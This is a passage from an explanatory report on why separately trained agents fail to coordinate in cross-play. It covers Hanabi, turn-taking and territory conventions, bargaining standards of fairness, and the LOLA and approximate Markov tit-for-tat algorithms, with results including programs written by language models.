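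The gains extended to play with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best combined Other-Play agent and one with the downloaded SAD agent, using the same deck for both. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the SAD agent. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives in this test. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two.

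### What Other-Play leaves behind

Shuffling the colours during training, as Other-Play does, doesn't prevent conventions that treat all colours alike. One SAD agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and a partner from another run has no basis for interpreting hints that way.

Muglich and colleagues give a smaller example. Two players choose between levers twice, see each other's first choice, and earn a point for each match. With three levers, Other-Play finds a good plan. Each player first chooses at random. If they match, they repeat the choice, and if they don't, both switch to the lever that neither used. This plan earns 4/3 points on average. With two levers, a mismatch leaves no unused lever to switch to. After a match, the players could both repeat or both switch, and either plan works. Relabelling the levers never turns one plan into the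 other, so Other-Play does not favour either, and separate runs can end up with different ones.

Other-Play also requires the developer to know the game's symmetries before training. Muglich and colleagues removed that requirement by learning transformations that preserve the scores of good policies, even if the transformations change the rules. For example, two ways of coordinating might earn the same total reward, but one earns it immediately and the other a step later. Relabelling the rules can't turn one into the other, yet separate training runs could settle on either. Their method takes several trained policies, swaps two actions and trains a network to reinterpret the agents' observations until the altered policies score well again. The transformations that best preserve the score then replace the known symmetries in Other-Play.

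In Hanabi, 11 learned transformations raised independent PPO's cross-play score from 4.02 to 21.64, while all 120 known colour permutations raised it only to 8.61. With the learned transformations, self-play fell slightly, from 24.04 to 23.74. Learned transformations did much worse on Overcooked V2, a set of cooking games in which players may have different information. On one kitchen layout, cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them shrank mainly because the agents became worse at self-play.

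*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a different limit. In its card game, two agents must privately choose the same one of five cards after seven rounds of pointing. Other-Play prevents a fixed preference for green or purple but gives the agents no way to agree on a card. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner's network was attending, and trained it to attend to objects that the partner would soon attend to. This gave higher cross-play scores than the methods they compared it with, in the card game and two harder ones. The method requires agents to share part of their internal workings, which developers who work separately would have to agree on.

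### More randomness during training

Forkel and colleagues found a much simpler remedy for cross-play failure in Hanabi. They raised the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the bonus for random actions, from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
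|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The high setting for five players was 0.08. With two players, the change nearly eliminated the gap, lowered self-play scores by only 0.03 points, and raised cross-play scores above the previous record of 24.30. A network that tracked public and private information separately did even better with five players, reaching 23.59 in cross-play. Although these runs differed only in seed, low-entropy agents still failed almost completely in games of four or five.

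Forkel and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why this can work. The entropy bonus alone is maximized by a single policy, which chooses uniformly at random. Above some finite weight on the bonus, training can end at only one policy, whatever policy it starts from. Relabelling that policy by a symmetry of the game must also give an endpoint, so relabelling leaves it unchanged. The policy therefore can't contain an arbitrary choice between symmetric options. The actions with the highest expected reward still have the highest probabilities, so removing the randomness afterwards can recover a strong policy. The proof covers exact training of a policy stored as a table. Forkel and colleagues withdrew a broader claim about training with noisy estimates after finding an error, though they still conjecture that it is true.

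A small game shows both the benefit and the limit of high-entropy training. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off as a signal, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or takes 1 point without guessing. Two opposite light codes each earn 10 in self-play but -10 with each other, which averages 0 across a large population split evenly between them. Showing the animal earns 7 with any competent partner, and high-entropy training finds that solution. If showing the animal takes 8 points instead of 3, it still earns 2 and remains the best plan that doesn't rely on an arbitrary code. But high-entropy training now leads Alice to end the game for 1 point, because Bob acts too randomly during training to make up for the 8 points she would lose.

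The same problem appears at full scale in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play performance only by using so much randomness that the agents no longer learned to play well.

In the cat and dog game, perfect cross-play scores can also hide a flaw in Bob's policy. At some intermediate entropy settings, Alice always shows the animal, so agents from different pairs trained at those settings score perfectly together. But Bob has learned to guess "cat" or "dog" when he sees the light, instead of taking the safe point. Alice never uses the light after training, so this habit appears only when Bob plays with a partner that does.

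### Programs written by language models

Since late 2026, the best cross-play scores on Overcooked V2 and Yokai have come from programs written by language models. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model a description of the game, a coding environment and two hours to write a policy as ordinary code. The model could test its program only in self-play, but it was told to do well with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. Each of six runs used a differently worded prompt and had no access to the others' work. The finished programs played without further help from the model.

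The table gives average cross-play scores on the six Overcooked V2 layouts. For each layout, "Best earlier method" is the highest score among the baselines Chirra and colleagues report, which include Other-Play and several kinds of training with diverse partners.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
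| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | -55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | -12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | -81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | -30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The test-time layouts require partners to form a convention while they play, which earlier methods could barely do. GPT-6 Astra's programs detected when a partner departed from a convention and tried to establish a new one. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, they scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. Independent PPO matched that self-play score but fell to 1.6 when paired with agents trained from other seeds, and Other-Play reached 4.8.

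Months earlier, language models had seemed poor at this. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested older models on the cat and dog game, with 5 points for showing the animal. Gemini 3 Pro interpreted a lit lamp as "cat", GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog", and each treated its reading as the natural one. Models that wrote programs in a single attempt often relied on alphabetical order, which fails if one model is given the game in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Hayler and colleagues had also told the models to aim for high cross-play, so that instruction alone does not explain the later success. Chirra and colleagues later used stronger models and let them revise their programs, and both changes appear to matter. Weaker models still did worse in the new tests, and repeated revision seemed essential for consistently high scores.

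But when Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, more capable models scored higher in self-play but also had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Their greater ability helped them invent better private codes.

The programs' success might come partly from what the models learned about these games before the experiment. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, and its programs also did well on two new layouts designed by the researchers, scoring 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for independent PPO. Programs from different companies' models were also largely compatible, but models trained on similar text may make similar assumptions about what a sensible partner would do. Agents trained from scratch don't have these shared assumptions.

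The programs' lead did not extend to Hanabi, where their best average between runs was 19.50 without supplied conventions and 21.11 with them, compared with 24.43 for high-entropy PPO. High-entropy training made agents compatible with each other but not with people's conventions. With a community-written bot that follows those conventions, high-entropy PPO scored only 4.41, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87, or 20.25 if the model first read a description of the conventions. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks in self-play and rewarded them for agreeing with a program's choices. One set of these hybrids, guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs, scored 24.14 across runs and 21.97 with the bot.

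### What carries over to mixed-motive games

Two causes of failure in Hanabi do not depend on the shared reward. First, agents trained together can break symmetries together in any game that has them. Two drivers who each want to go first must still decide who does, and separate training runs may choose differently. Second, a stranger can create situations that never arose between training partners. Bob's untested habit of trusting the light has a close counterpart in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents that always cooperate never reveal how they would respond to a defection.

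The remedies carry over less well to mixed-motive games. Other-Play shuffles options that the rules do not distinguish, but the composers in Bach or Stravinsky are not interchangeable. Swapping their names changes which player gets 3 and which gets 2, unless the players swap places too. In the asymmetric version, making both swaps still changes the payoffs. Other-Play would have nothing to shuffle there, yet two agents could still keep choosing different concerts. Forkel and colleagues' theorem also covers only common-payoff games.

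In Hanabi, it makes no difference to either player whether "red" or "blue" means "play". An agent can adopt its partner's code without giving up any reward, and it has no reason to suspect that a hint is deceptive. When interests conflict, the choice of convention also decides who gets more, so an agent that readily gives way may let a stubborn partner take the larger share. Even a safe fallback like showing Bob the animal raises the question of who should give up reward to use it.

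Hanabi agents also have no reason to punish each other, because they share a score. A misread hint may lose them a life, but both still gain from every card they can add to the stacks. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a single misunderstood move can permanently end cooperation between grim-trigger agents.

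## Turn-taking, territory and other arbitrary conventions

Players whose interests conflict can often share a benefit fairly, but they still have to settle who goes first or who owns what. For example, two drivers who meet every day at a one-lane bridge could agree to take turns. Over a year, it hardly matters who crosses first on the first day, so neither driver has much reason to prefer one order over the other, but taking turns fails if they follow different orders.

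### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky can alternate between B, which gives the first player 3 and the second 2, and S, which reverses those payoffs. Each then averages 2.5 a round. Human pairs tend to alternate, but GPT-4 played badly with a partner that did, according to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023).

A pair can start with either composer. Suppose run 1 learned to choose B in odd rounds and S in even rounds, while run 2 learned the reverse. The table shows what happens when run 1's row player meets run 2's column player.

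| Round | Row player (run 1) | Column player (run 2) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | S | 0, 0 |
| 2 | S | B | 0, 0 |
| 3 | B | S | 0, 0 |
| 4 | S | B | 0, 0 |

Both agents learned a fair rule that earned them 2.5 a round with their original partners, but when paired with each other they earn nothing in every round. If each run is equally likely to start with either composer, half of all pairings between runs will fail in this way.

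### After a mismatch

These two agents fail permanently because they follow the round number and ignore each other. If each agent instead responded to the previous round, choosing S after both chose B and B after both chose S, the pair would keep alternating once they had matched. This rule doesn't specify whether an agent should repeat its last choice or switch after a mismatch.

| Row player | Column player | Next round |
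|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Repeats | Same mismatch |
| Switches | Switches | Opposite mismatch |
| Repeats | Switches | Match |
| Switches | Repeats | Match |

If both agents always repeat or both always switch, they keep failing to coordinate. If one repeats and the other switches, they lose a single round and then alternate normally.

Agents can also choose at random. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents switch after a mismatch. The probability that they match in the next round is

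r = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

and the expected number of lost rounds, including the first, is 1/r. If both agents switch half the time, r is one half and they can expect to lose two rounds, which costs each of them about 5 points. In fact, one such agent is enough. When p is one half, r is one half whatever the value of q, so an agent that randomises evenly will eventually get back in step with a partner that always repeats or always switches.

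Self-play rarely trains agents' responses to a mismatch in turn-taking. Once a pair alternates reliably, mismatches happen only when one agent tries an unusual action, so reward has little influence on what the agents do next. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, distinguish two definitions of equilibrium. The weaker one requires each policy to be a best response only in situations that arise during play. Two agents that would stay stuck after a mismatch can meet this definition, because they never mismatch with each other. The stronger one requires a best response from every possible situation. This rules out a pair that would both repeat their actions after a mismatch, since either agent would do better by switching.

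Even the stronger definition does not make separate runs compatible, because the rule for repairing a mismatch is itself a convention. In one run, the row player may learn to repeat after a mismatch while the column player switches, and in another run they may learn the opposite. Both pairs recover at once in self-play. But if the row player from the first run is paired with the column player from the second, both will repeat and stay stuck. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that learning algorithms find equilibria of the stronger kind less easily.

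An agent that randomises after a mismatch can work with partners that start with either B or S. *ConventionPlay* allows for such agents by formally defining each convention as a set of policies and letting the sets overlap, since an adaptive policy may be able to follow several conventions.

However, randomness helps only after coordination has failed. According to *How individuals learn to take turns*, which studies drivers choosing between routes, coordinated alternation requires almost deterministic behaviour. In its model, players sometimes change how they respond to a situation if their recent payoff in it was below their average, so they can keep a pattern that works and abandon one that doesn't. Agents in a cross-play test usually have fixed policies, so they can adapt this way only if they learned to during training.

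People take turns more readily when they can see that they are about to choose the same option. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments that Hawkins and Goldstone ran with the game Battle of the Exes. Two players earn nothing if they choose the same option, and if they choose different options, one gets a larger reward than the other. When players could watch each other move towards an option before committing, turn-taking became much more common, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Seeing the other player's movement lets one of them give way before either loses anything.

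### Territory

Ownership can settle a conflict without the players having to keep track of turns. The standard example of such a conflict is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players' total payoff is highest when both swerve, but then either player would gain by being the only one to go straight. In each of the game's two pure-strategy equilibria, one player swerves and the other goes straight.

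Suppose one player in every meeting is the owner, perhaps because it arrived first, and each player is the owner half the time. Agents in group A have learned that the owner goes straight and the intruder swerves, while agents in group B have learned the reverse. In the table, the first agent's payoff comes first.

| Pairing | First agent is the owner | Second agent is the owner | Average for each |
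|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| B with B | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2.5 |
| A with B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1.5 |

When an agent from A is the owner, both it and the agent from B go straight and crash. When the agent from B is the owner, both swerve. Their average of 1.5 is lower than the 2 they would get by ignoring ownership and each tossing a separate coin. An experimenter who tested only meetings in which B's agent was the owner would see both agents earn 3 and might conclude that strangers cooperate better than training partners.

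Both agents lose equally when their rules clash, and either could raise its average payoff to 2.5 by adopting the other's rule. But if one agent is nearly always the owner, the choice of rule also decides who earns more.

Biologists call the rule that owners go straight the bourgeois strategy and associate it with John Maynard Smith's work on animal conflict. An animal following it fights for territory it holds and gives way on territory that another animal holds. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* extends the model to cases where a player's chance of being an owner is not one half, and finds that the strategy is robust as long as that chance is above zero.

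Under the opposite rule, often called paradoxical, hosts give way to visitors, which seems strange to people who are used to property. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), simulated agents that learned by reinforcement and chose whom to interact with strongly tended to learn this rule. They could avoid aggressive neighbours, which favoured hosts that gave way. The bourgeois rule usually appeared only if hosts gained much more than visitors from being aggressive. A bias like this would make separate runs more likely to agree, even though either rule would work. It also means a developer cannot assume that agents will learn the rule people find natural.

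Players must differ in some way to break the symmetry between them, but not every difference leads to a fair result. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* reports that two identical copies of a learning agent had trouble breaking symmetry in Chicken. Giving one copy a different search depth broke the symmetry, but that copy became dominant and the two did not take turns.

### Focal points and shared coin tosses

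People can often coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out, known as a focal point. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place. Most chose Grand Central station. They point out that the participants were Yale students, who would normally have taken a train to that station. The answer stood out to them because they shared this experience.

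Two agents can use "player 1 goes first" as a focal rule for taking turns only if both receive the same numbering. In many games, each agent sees the world from its own point of view. In the apple-gathering game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), each agent appears blue to itself and red to the others. If the rule were that blue goes first, every agent would try to go first.

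Players can also coordinate through a shared random signal, such as the coin toss that offered a compromise in Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose B on heads and S on tails, neither can gain by deviating alone, since their choices would no longer match. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action depends on a signal and no player gains by departing from the plan if the others follow it. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in a 1974 paper, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*.

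The ownership rules in Chicken are also correlated equilibria, with ownership replacing the coin. Private signals can give slightly higher average payoffs. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only the first player swerves, or only the second does. It tells each player what to do but not what it told the other. A player told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it earns 4 by obeying and would earn 3 by swerving. A player told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. It expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 by obeying and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 by going straight, so it has no reason to disobey. Each player averages about 2.67, compared with 2.5 under an ownership rule.

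The coin toss works between strangers only if they see the same coin and interpret it the same way. Agents from one training run could learn that heads means B, while agents from another learn that heads means S. If paired, they would mismatch on every toss, so adding a coin during training may just create another arbitrary convention. Köster and colleagues note that game theorists treat the source of the signal as outside the game. Developers who train their agents separately would need to agree on a source and on what its signals mean.

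### Conventions in larger groups

Köster and colleagues studied how a convention develops among agents with different preferences. They used Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game described earlier, with 24 agents and 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent usually earns 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. It can also change the colour of unripe berries. Berries of common colours ripen faster, so everyone benefits if one colour dominates, but each group of agents would prefer its own favourite.

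In one long run, the groups favouring each colour had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group first planted its own favourite. Red, the largest group's favourite, gradually spread, and the blue group and later the yellow group switched to planting it. Even when all the agents had the same favourite, planting stopped once about 58% of the berries shared a colour. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

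With four groups of equal size, the agents competed to replant the field and earned little. But if one colour was brighter than the rest, it became established. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the way convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, add up their inputs. Brightness worked as a focal point, although the agents did not reason that others would also respond to it. Separate runs with similar networks and the same images might settle on the same colour for this reason.

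Köster and colleagues did not pair agents from separate runs, so cross-play failure in this game is an inference, though one of their experiments makes it plausible. They trained 12 networks and filled the 24 places at random in each episode, so the most popular colour could change from one episode to the next. The agents did not learn to switch colours quickly when the group changed. An agent from a population that plants red would therefore probably keep planting red among agents that plant green.

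There are also reasons to expect limited damage. Runs with other seeds gave similar results when red had the largest group, so those populations might well be compatible. A single newcomer can also eat whatever is ripe, and its planting has little effect on such a large field.

Perolat and colleagues observed territorial behavior in a game where 12 agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and an area stripped bare stays that way until the episode ends. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. In one experiment, the only agent that could use the beam learned to keep the others out of a small area and harvested apples there sustainably, while the others exhausted most of the map.

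When every agent had a beam, results depended on how easily an agent could defend an area. On maps divided by walls into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out took the largest share of the apples. This lead faded when the regions were equally productive but lasted when one was richer. Maps with more entrances or no inner walls produced no such advantage.

These agents had no agreed rule about who owned an area. Whichever agent first learned to defend an area owned it, and another run could have produced a different owner. If two agents met after each had learned to hold the richest region, they might fight over it, like two drivers in a game of Chicken who both go straight.

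This failure is also inferred, not measured. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that used the beam with agents that did not, but only to estimate how rewards depended on the mix, and they report no cross-play between seeds. A fight might not even lower the total reward. In their main experiment, the total rose as agents learned to attack each other more often, because the removed agents were not picking apples, which let the supply recover.

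### Learning a group's convention from observed play

Lerer and Peysakhovich paired separately trained agents in a traffic game, where ten agents move around a grid and can see only nearby vehicles. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 5 for colliding with another agent. They trained 20 groups, some of which learned to drive on the left and others on the right. When they placed one agent from one group with nine from another, the lone agent earned less if the two groups drove on different sides.

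This is a measured cross-play failure in a game where each agent has its own reward, but the conflict of interest is weak. Lerer and Peysakhovich say their agents have no incentive to deviate from cooperation and only need to learn the right convention.

Their remedy, observationally augmented self-play, uses a small sample of how the existing group behaves. A new agent still trains with simulated partners, but each of them also gets credit for choosing the actions that the real group chose. For agent i, training maximises

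expected reward + λ × Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of situation s and action a for that agent, and λ sets how much the observations count. In the traffic game, two observations for each of the ten agents were enough to lead training to the correct side of the road. The same 20 observations were far too few for an agent to learn to drive by imitation alone.

This small number of observations is enough because the agents learn to drive through self-play, and the observations only have to guide self-play towards one of the conventions it could reach. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simpler learning rule, in which players take turns adopting the best response to each other. They assume that the more closely one player follows a convention, the more closely the other's best response follows it too. Under this assumption, initializing the players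 with the observed actions enlarges the set of starting policies that lead to the group's convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) calls this set the convention's basin of attraction.

The method also worked in two other games. In one, a speaker uses 20 symbols to direct a listener to one of three landmarks. There are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, and agents trained separately did poorly when paired. Simple imitation was enough to train speakers but failed badly for listeners, which also needed self-play.

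The other game was a stag hunt. Each plant was worth 1 point to the agent that stepped on it, and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it together. Agents trained together by ordinary self-play collected plants and never learned to hunt stags together, so Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rewards to produce a partner that did. New agents trained on the original rewards often learned to hunt with this partner after seeing a moderate amount of its play, and they earned more than the ordinary self-play pairs.

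For turn-taking, observing a single round would show which composer a group chooses in odd rounds. But a group that alternates smoothly rarely mismatches, so its play may reveal nothing about how its members would recover from a mismatch. The method also requires a sample of the group's behaviour before training ends, which an agent meeting a stranger will not have. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with partly conflicting incentives to future work.

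### Why five driving policies agreed

Separately trained driving agents do not always adopt incompatible conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* took a policy trained to imitate drivers in one city and adapted it to another by self-play on the new city's map. It compared five seeds at many points during training, and average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point for any of the three pairs of cities. At one point in the adaptation from Boston to Singapore, both were 92.7%.

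The study attributes this result to two features of training. All five runs started from the same imitation policy, and a penalty discouraged them from moving far from it. The runs were therefore less independent than the 20 traffic groups, which had no human driving to start from. The shared starting policy could plausibly have given all five runs the same habits about when to yield or merge.

A shared starting point cannot explain why the adapted policies all drove on the same side of the road. Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so the policies had to abandon the side they started with. The map determined the side, because the training program placed vehicles in lanes facing the direction of traffic and gave them destinations further along those lanes. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, by contrast, nothing indicated which side to use.

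The test scenes may also have required little coordination. They lasted nine seconds, and the median Singapore scene began with three vehicles, some of them parked. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination in time, even after a collision, so the success rate could miss some failed encounters. However, a separate score for realistic driving, which takes collisions into account, was also almost unchanged in cross-play.

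The policies succeeded less often when the other vehicles replayed recorded human journeys. The study suggests that this was because those vehicles did not share the policies' conventions, for example about yielding. But recorded vehicles cannot react, so they might have caused trouble even for a driver who knew the local conventions.

In the same study, policies trained from scratch on the Singapore map, without the imitation policy or the penalty, reached about 99% success in self-play. Pairing those policies across seeds would show whether the shared starting point was necessary, but the study reports no such test.

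## Bargaining games and competing standards of fairness

Each rule for dividing a gain favours someone, and reasonable people disagree about which is fair, whereas it makes little difference to drivers whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Stastny and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents trained by people who disagree about fairness may fail to cooperate, even if every developer wanted them to. They presented the argument and their experiments at two workshops of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Their results are still the most direct evidence of cross-play failure in mixed-motive games.

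### One cooperative outcome or several

Most research on cooperation between learning agents uses social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, for example, each player should leave the other's coins alone. Two developers can independently train agents for that outcome, and the agents will probably cooperate with each other.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, uses Thomas Schelling's story about the sale of a house. The buyer sends an agent authorised to pay at most $16,000, and the board that set this limit can't meet again for months. A seller who knows this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there will be no sale. A trained policy is in much the same position as the buyer's agent,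 because training settles how it will trade its owner's interests against the other side's, and it can't go back for new instructions.

Cross-play can fail because developers disagree about what is fair, even if none of them is greedy. Such disagreement can arise in asymmetric games, which may offer no compromise as obvious as the coin toss in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when agents are trained separately according to conflicting welfare functions.

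### What each standard recommends

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 1 if both choose B, and each gets 2 if both choose S. Suppose they play many rounds, always match, and choose B in a fraction p of them. The row player then averages 2 + 2p and the column player 2 − p. Every value of p is Pareto optimal, since raising it helps the row player and hurts the column player.

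Different welfare functions lead to different values of p. Some measure each player's gain over the disagreement point, which is the payoffs the players get if they don't agree. Here both payoffs are zero.

| Welfare function | Quantity to maximise | Best p | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of payoffs, 4 + p | 1 | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller gain, 2 − p | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Product of gains, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |

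The Nash product is 4 at either extreme and 4.5 in the middle, so it is higher when the players alternate between the concerts or toss a shared coin. Another well-known standard, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of its highest possible payoff, which is 4 for the row player and 2 for the column player. At p = 1/2 each gets three quarters of that payoff, so the two standards agree here.

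The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not always agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse agent dividing a pie. If the first values a share s at s and the second values it at √s, the Nash solution gives the risk-neutral agent 66.7% of the pie and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. The paper calls the decision between them "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so a better learning algorithm would not settle it.

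Stastny and colleagues list the properties people use to argue for one standard over another. All four standards lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes and are impartial, meaning it doesn't matter which player is called player 1. They differ on three other properties.

| | Unaffected by units | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Resource monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
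| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |

A standard is independent of irrelevant alternatives if its ranking of two outcomes never depends on a third. It is resource monotonic if no player ends up worse off when there is more to share.

The first property matters because rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome the other two standards favour. If the column player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, as if counted in dimes instead of dollars, the players' situation stays the same, but B now gives 4 and 10, and S gives 2 and 20. The utilitarian standard switches to S, with a total of 22 against 14, and the egalitarian standard switches to B, where the smaller payoff is 4 instead of 2. The Nash product still peaks at p = 1/2. Two developers who both call themselves utilitarians could therefore train for opposite outcomes if they measured the column player's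 interests on different scales.

One response is to rescale each player's payoffs so that their maximum is 1, then add them up. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an axiomatic argument for this approach, known as relative utilitarianism. But in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky the rescaled total is (2 + 2p)/4 + (2 − p)/2, which is 1.5 for every p. All efficient outcomes therefore score equally, so the rule doesn't help two developers choose the same one.

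Theorists continue to propose new standards of fairness. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) adds one to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, and says that none of the three is strictly better than the others. Stastny and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on people's preferences as inconclusive, so asking people what they think is fair might not help much in choosing between standards either.

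Still, welfare functions can rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is Pareto optimal because the column player does best there. But an impartial standard must treat (1, 11) like (11, 1), and both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1). A developer who insisted on (1, 11) would just be demanding more for the column player. Normative disagreement is about the outcomes that pass this kind of test.

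### How LOLA learns

Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas. One was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an opponent-shaping method by Foerster and colleagues.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected rewards. An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed. It works out which small change to θ₁ would raise V₁ fastest, a direction known as the gradient and written ∇θ₁V₁, and takes a step of size δ that way:

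θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁V₁

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take such a step too, changing θ₂ by Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂V₂, where η is the partner's step size. It tries to raise the reward it will get after that step, which is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇θ₂V₁

The partner's step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. Agent 1 can therefore influence the step by changing its own policy. Differentiating through the partner's step gives the LOLA update:

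θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁V₁ + δη (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂

The new term multiplies two effects. ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's learning, and ∇θ₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this term rewards retaliation. If agent 1 becomes more likely to defect after its partner defects, cooperation becomes more profitable for the partner, so the partner's next learning step is towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. Ordinary learners ignore this effect. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98, which indicates almost constant defection.

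LOLA contains no welfare function. Each agent tries to increase its own reward, and the update does not favour an equal split over an unequal one. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

### How approximate Markov tit-for-tat works

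The second algorithm was approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed for games where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but copying a step to the left in the Coin Game would make no sense. The agent instead needs a model of cooperative play and an estimate of how much its partner gains by departing from it.

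It first learns two policies in self-play. Each agent is rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs to learn the cooperative policy, and with only its own payoff to learn the defecting policy.

When it meets a partner, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's actions, it calculates a debit:

D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, c)

Here s is the situation, a is the partner's action, and c is the action the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place. Q₂ is the total reward the partner can expect after an action if both players cooperate from then on. The debit is therefore the extra reward the partner can expect from taking a instead of the cooperative action c.

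The agent adds up these debits and cooperates while the total stays below a threshold. If the total crosses the threshold, the agent simulates the game to find how long it must defect so that the partner loses more than it gained. It switches to the defecting policy for that long, then resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

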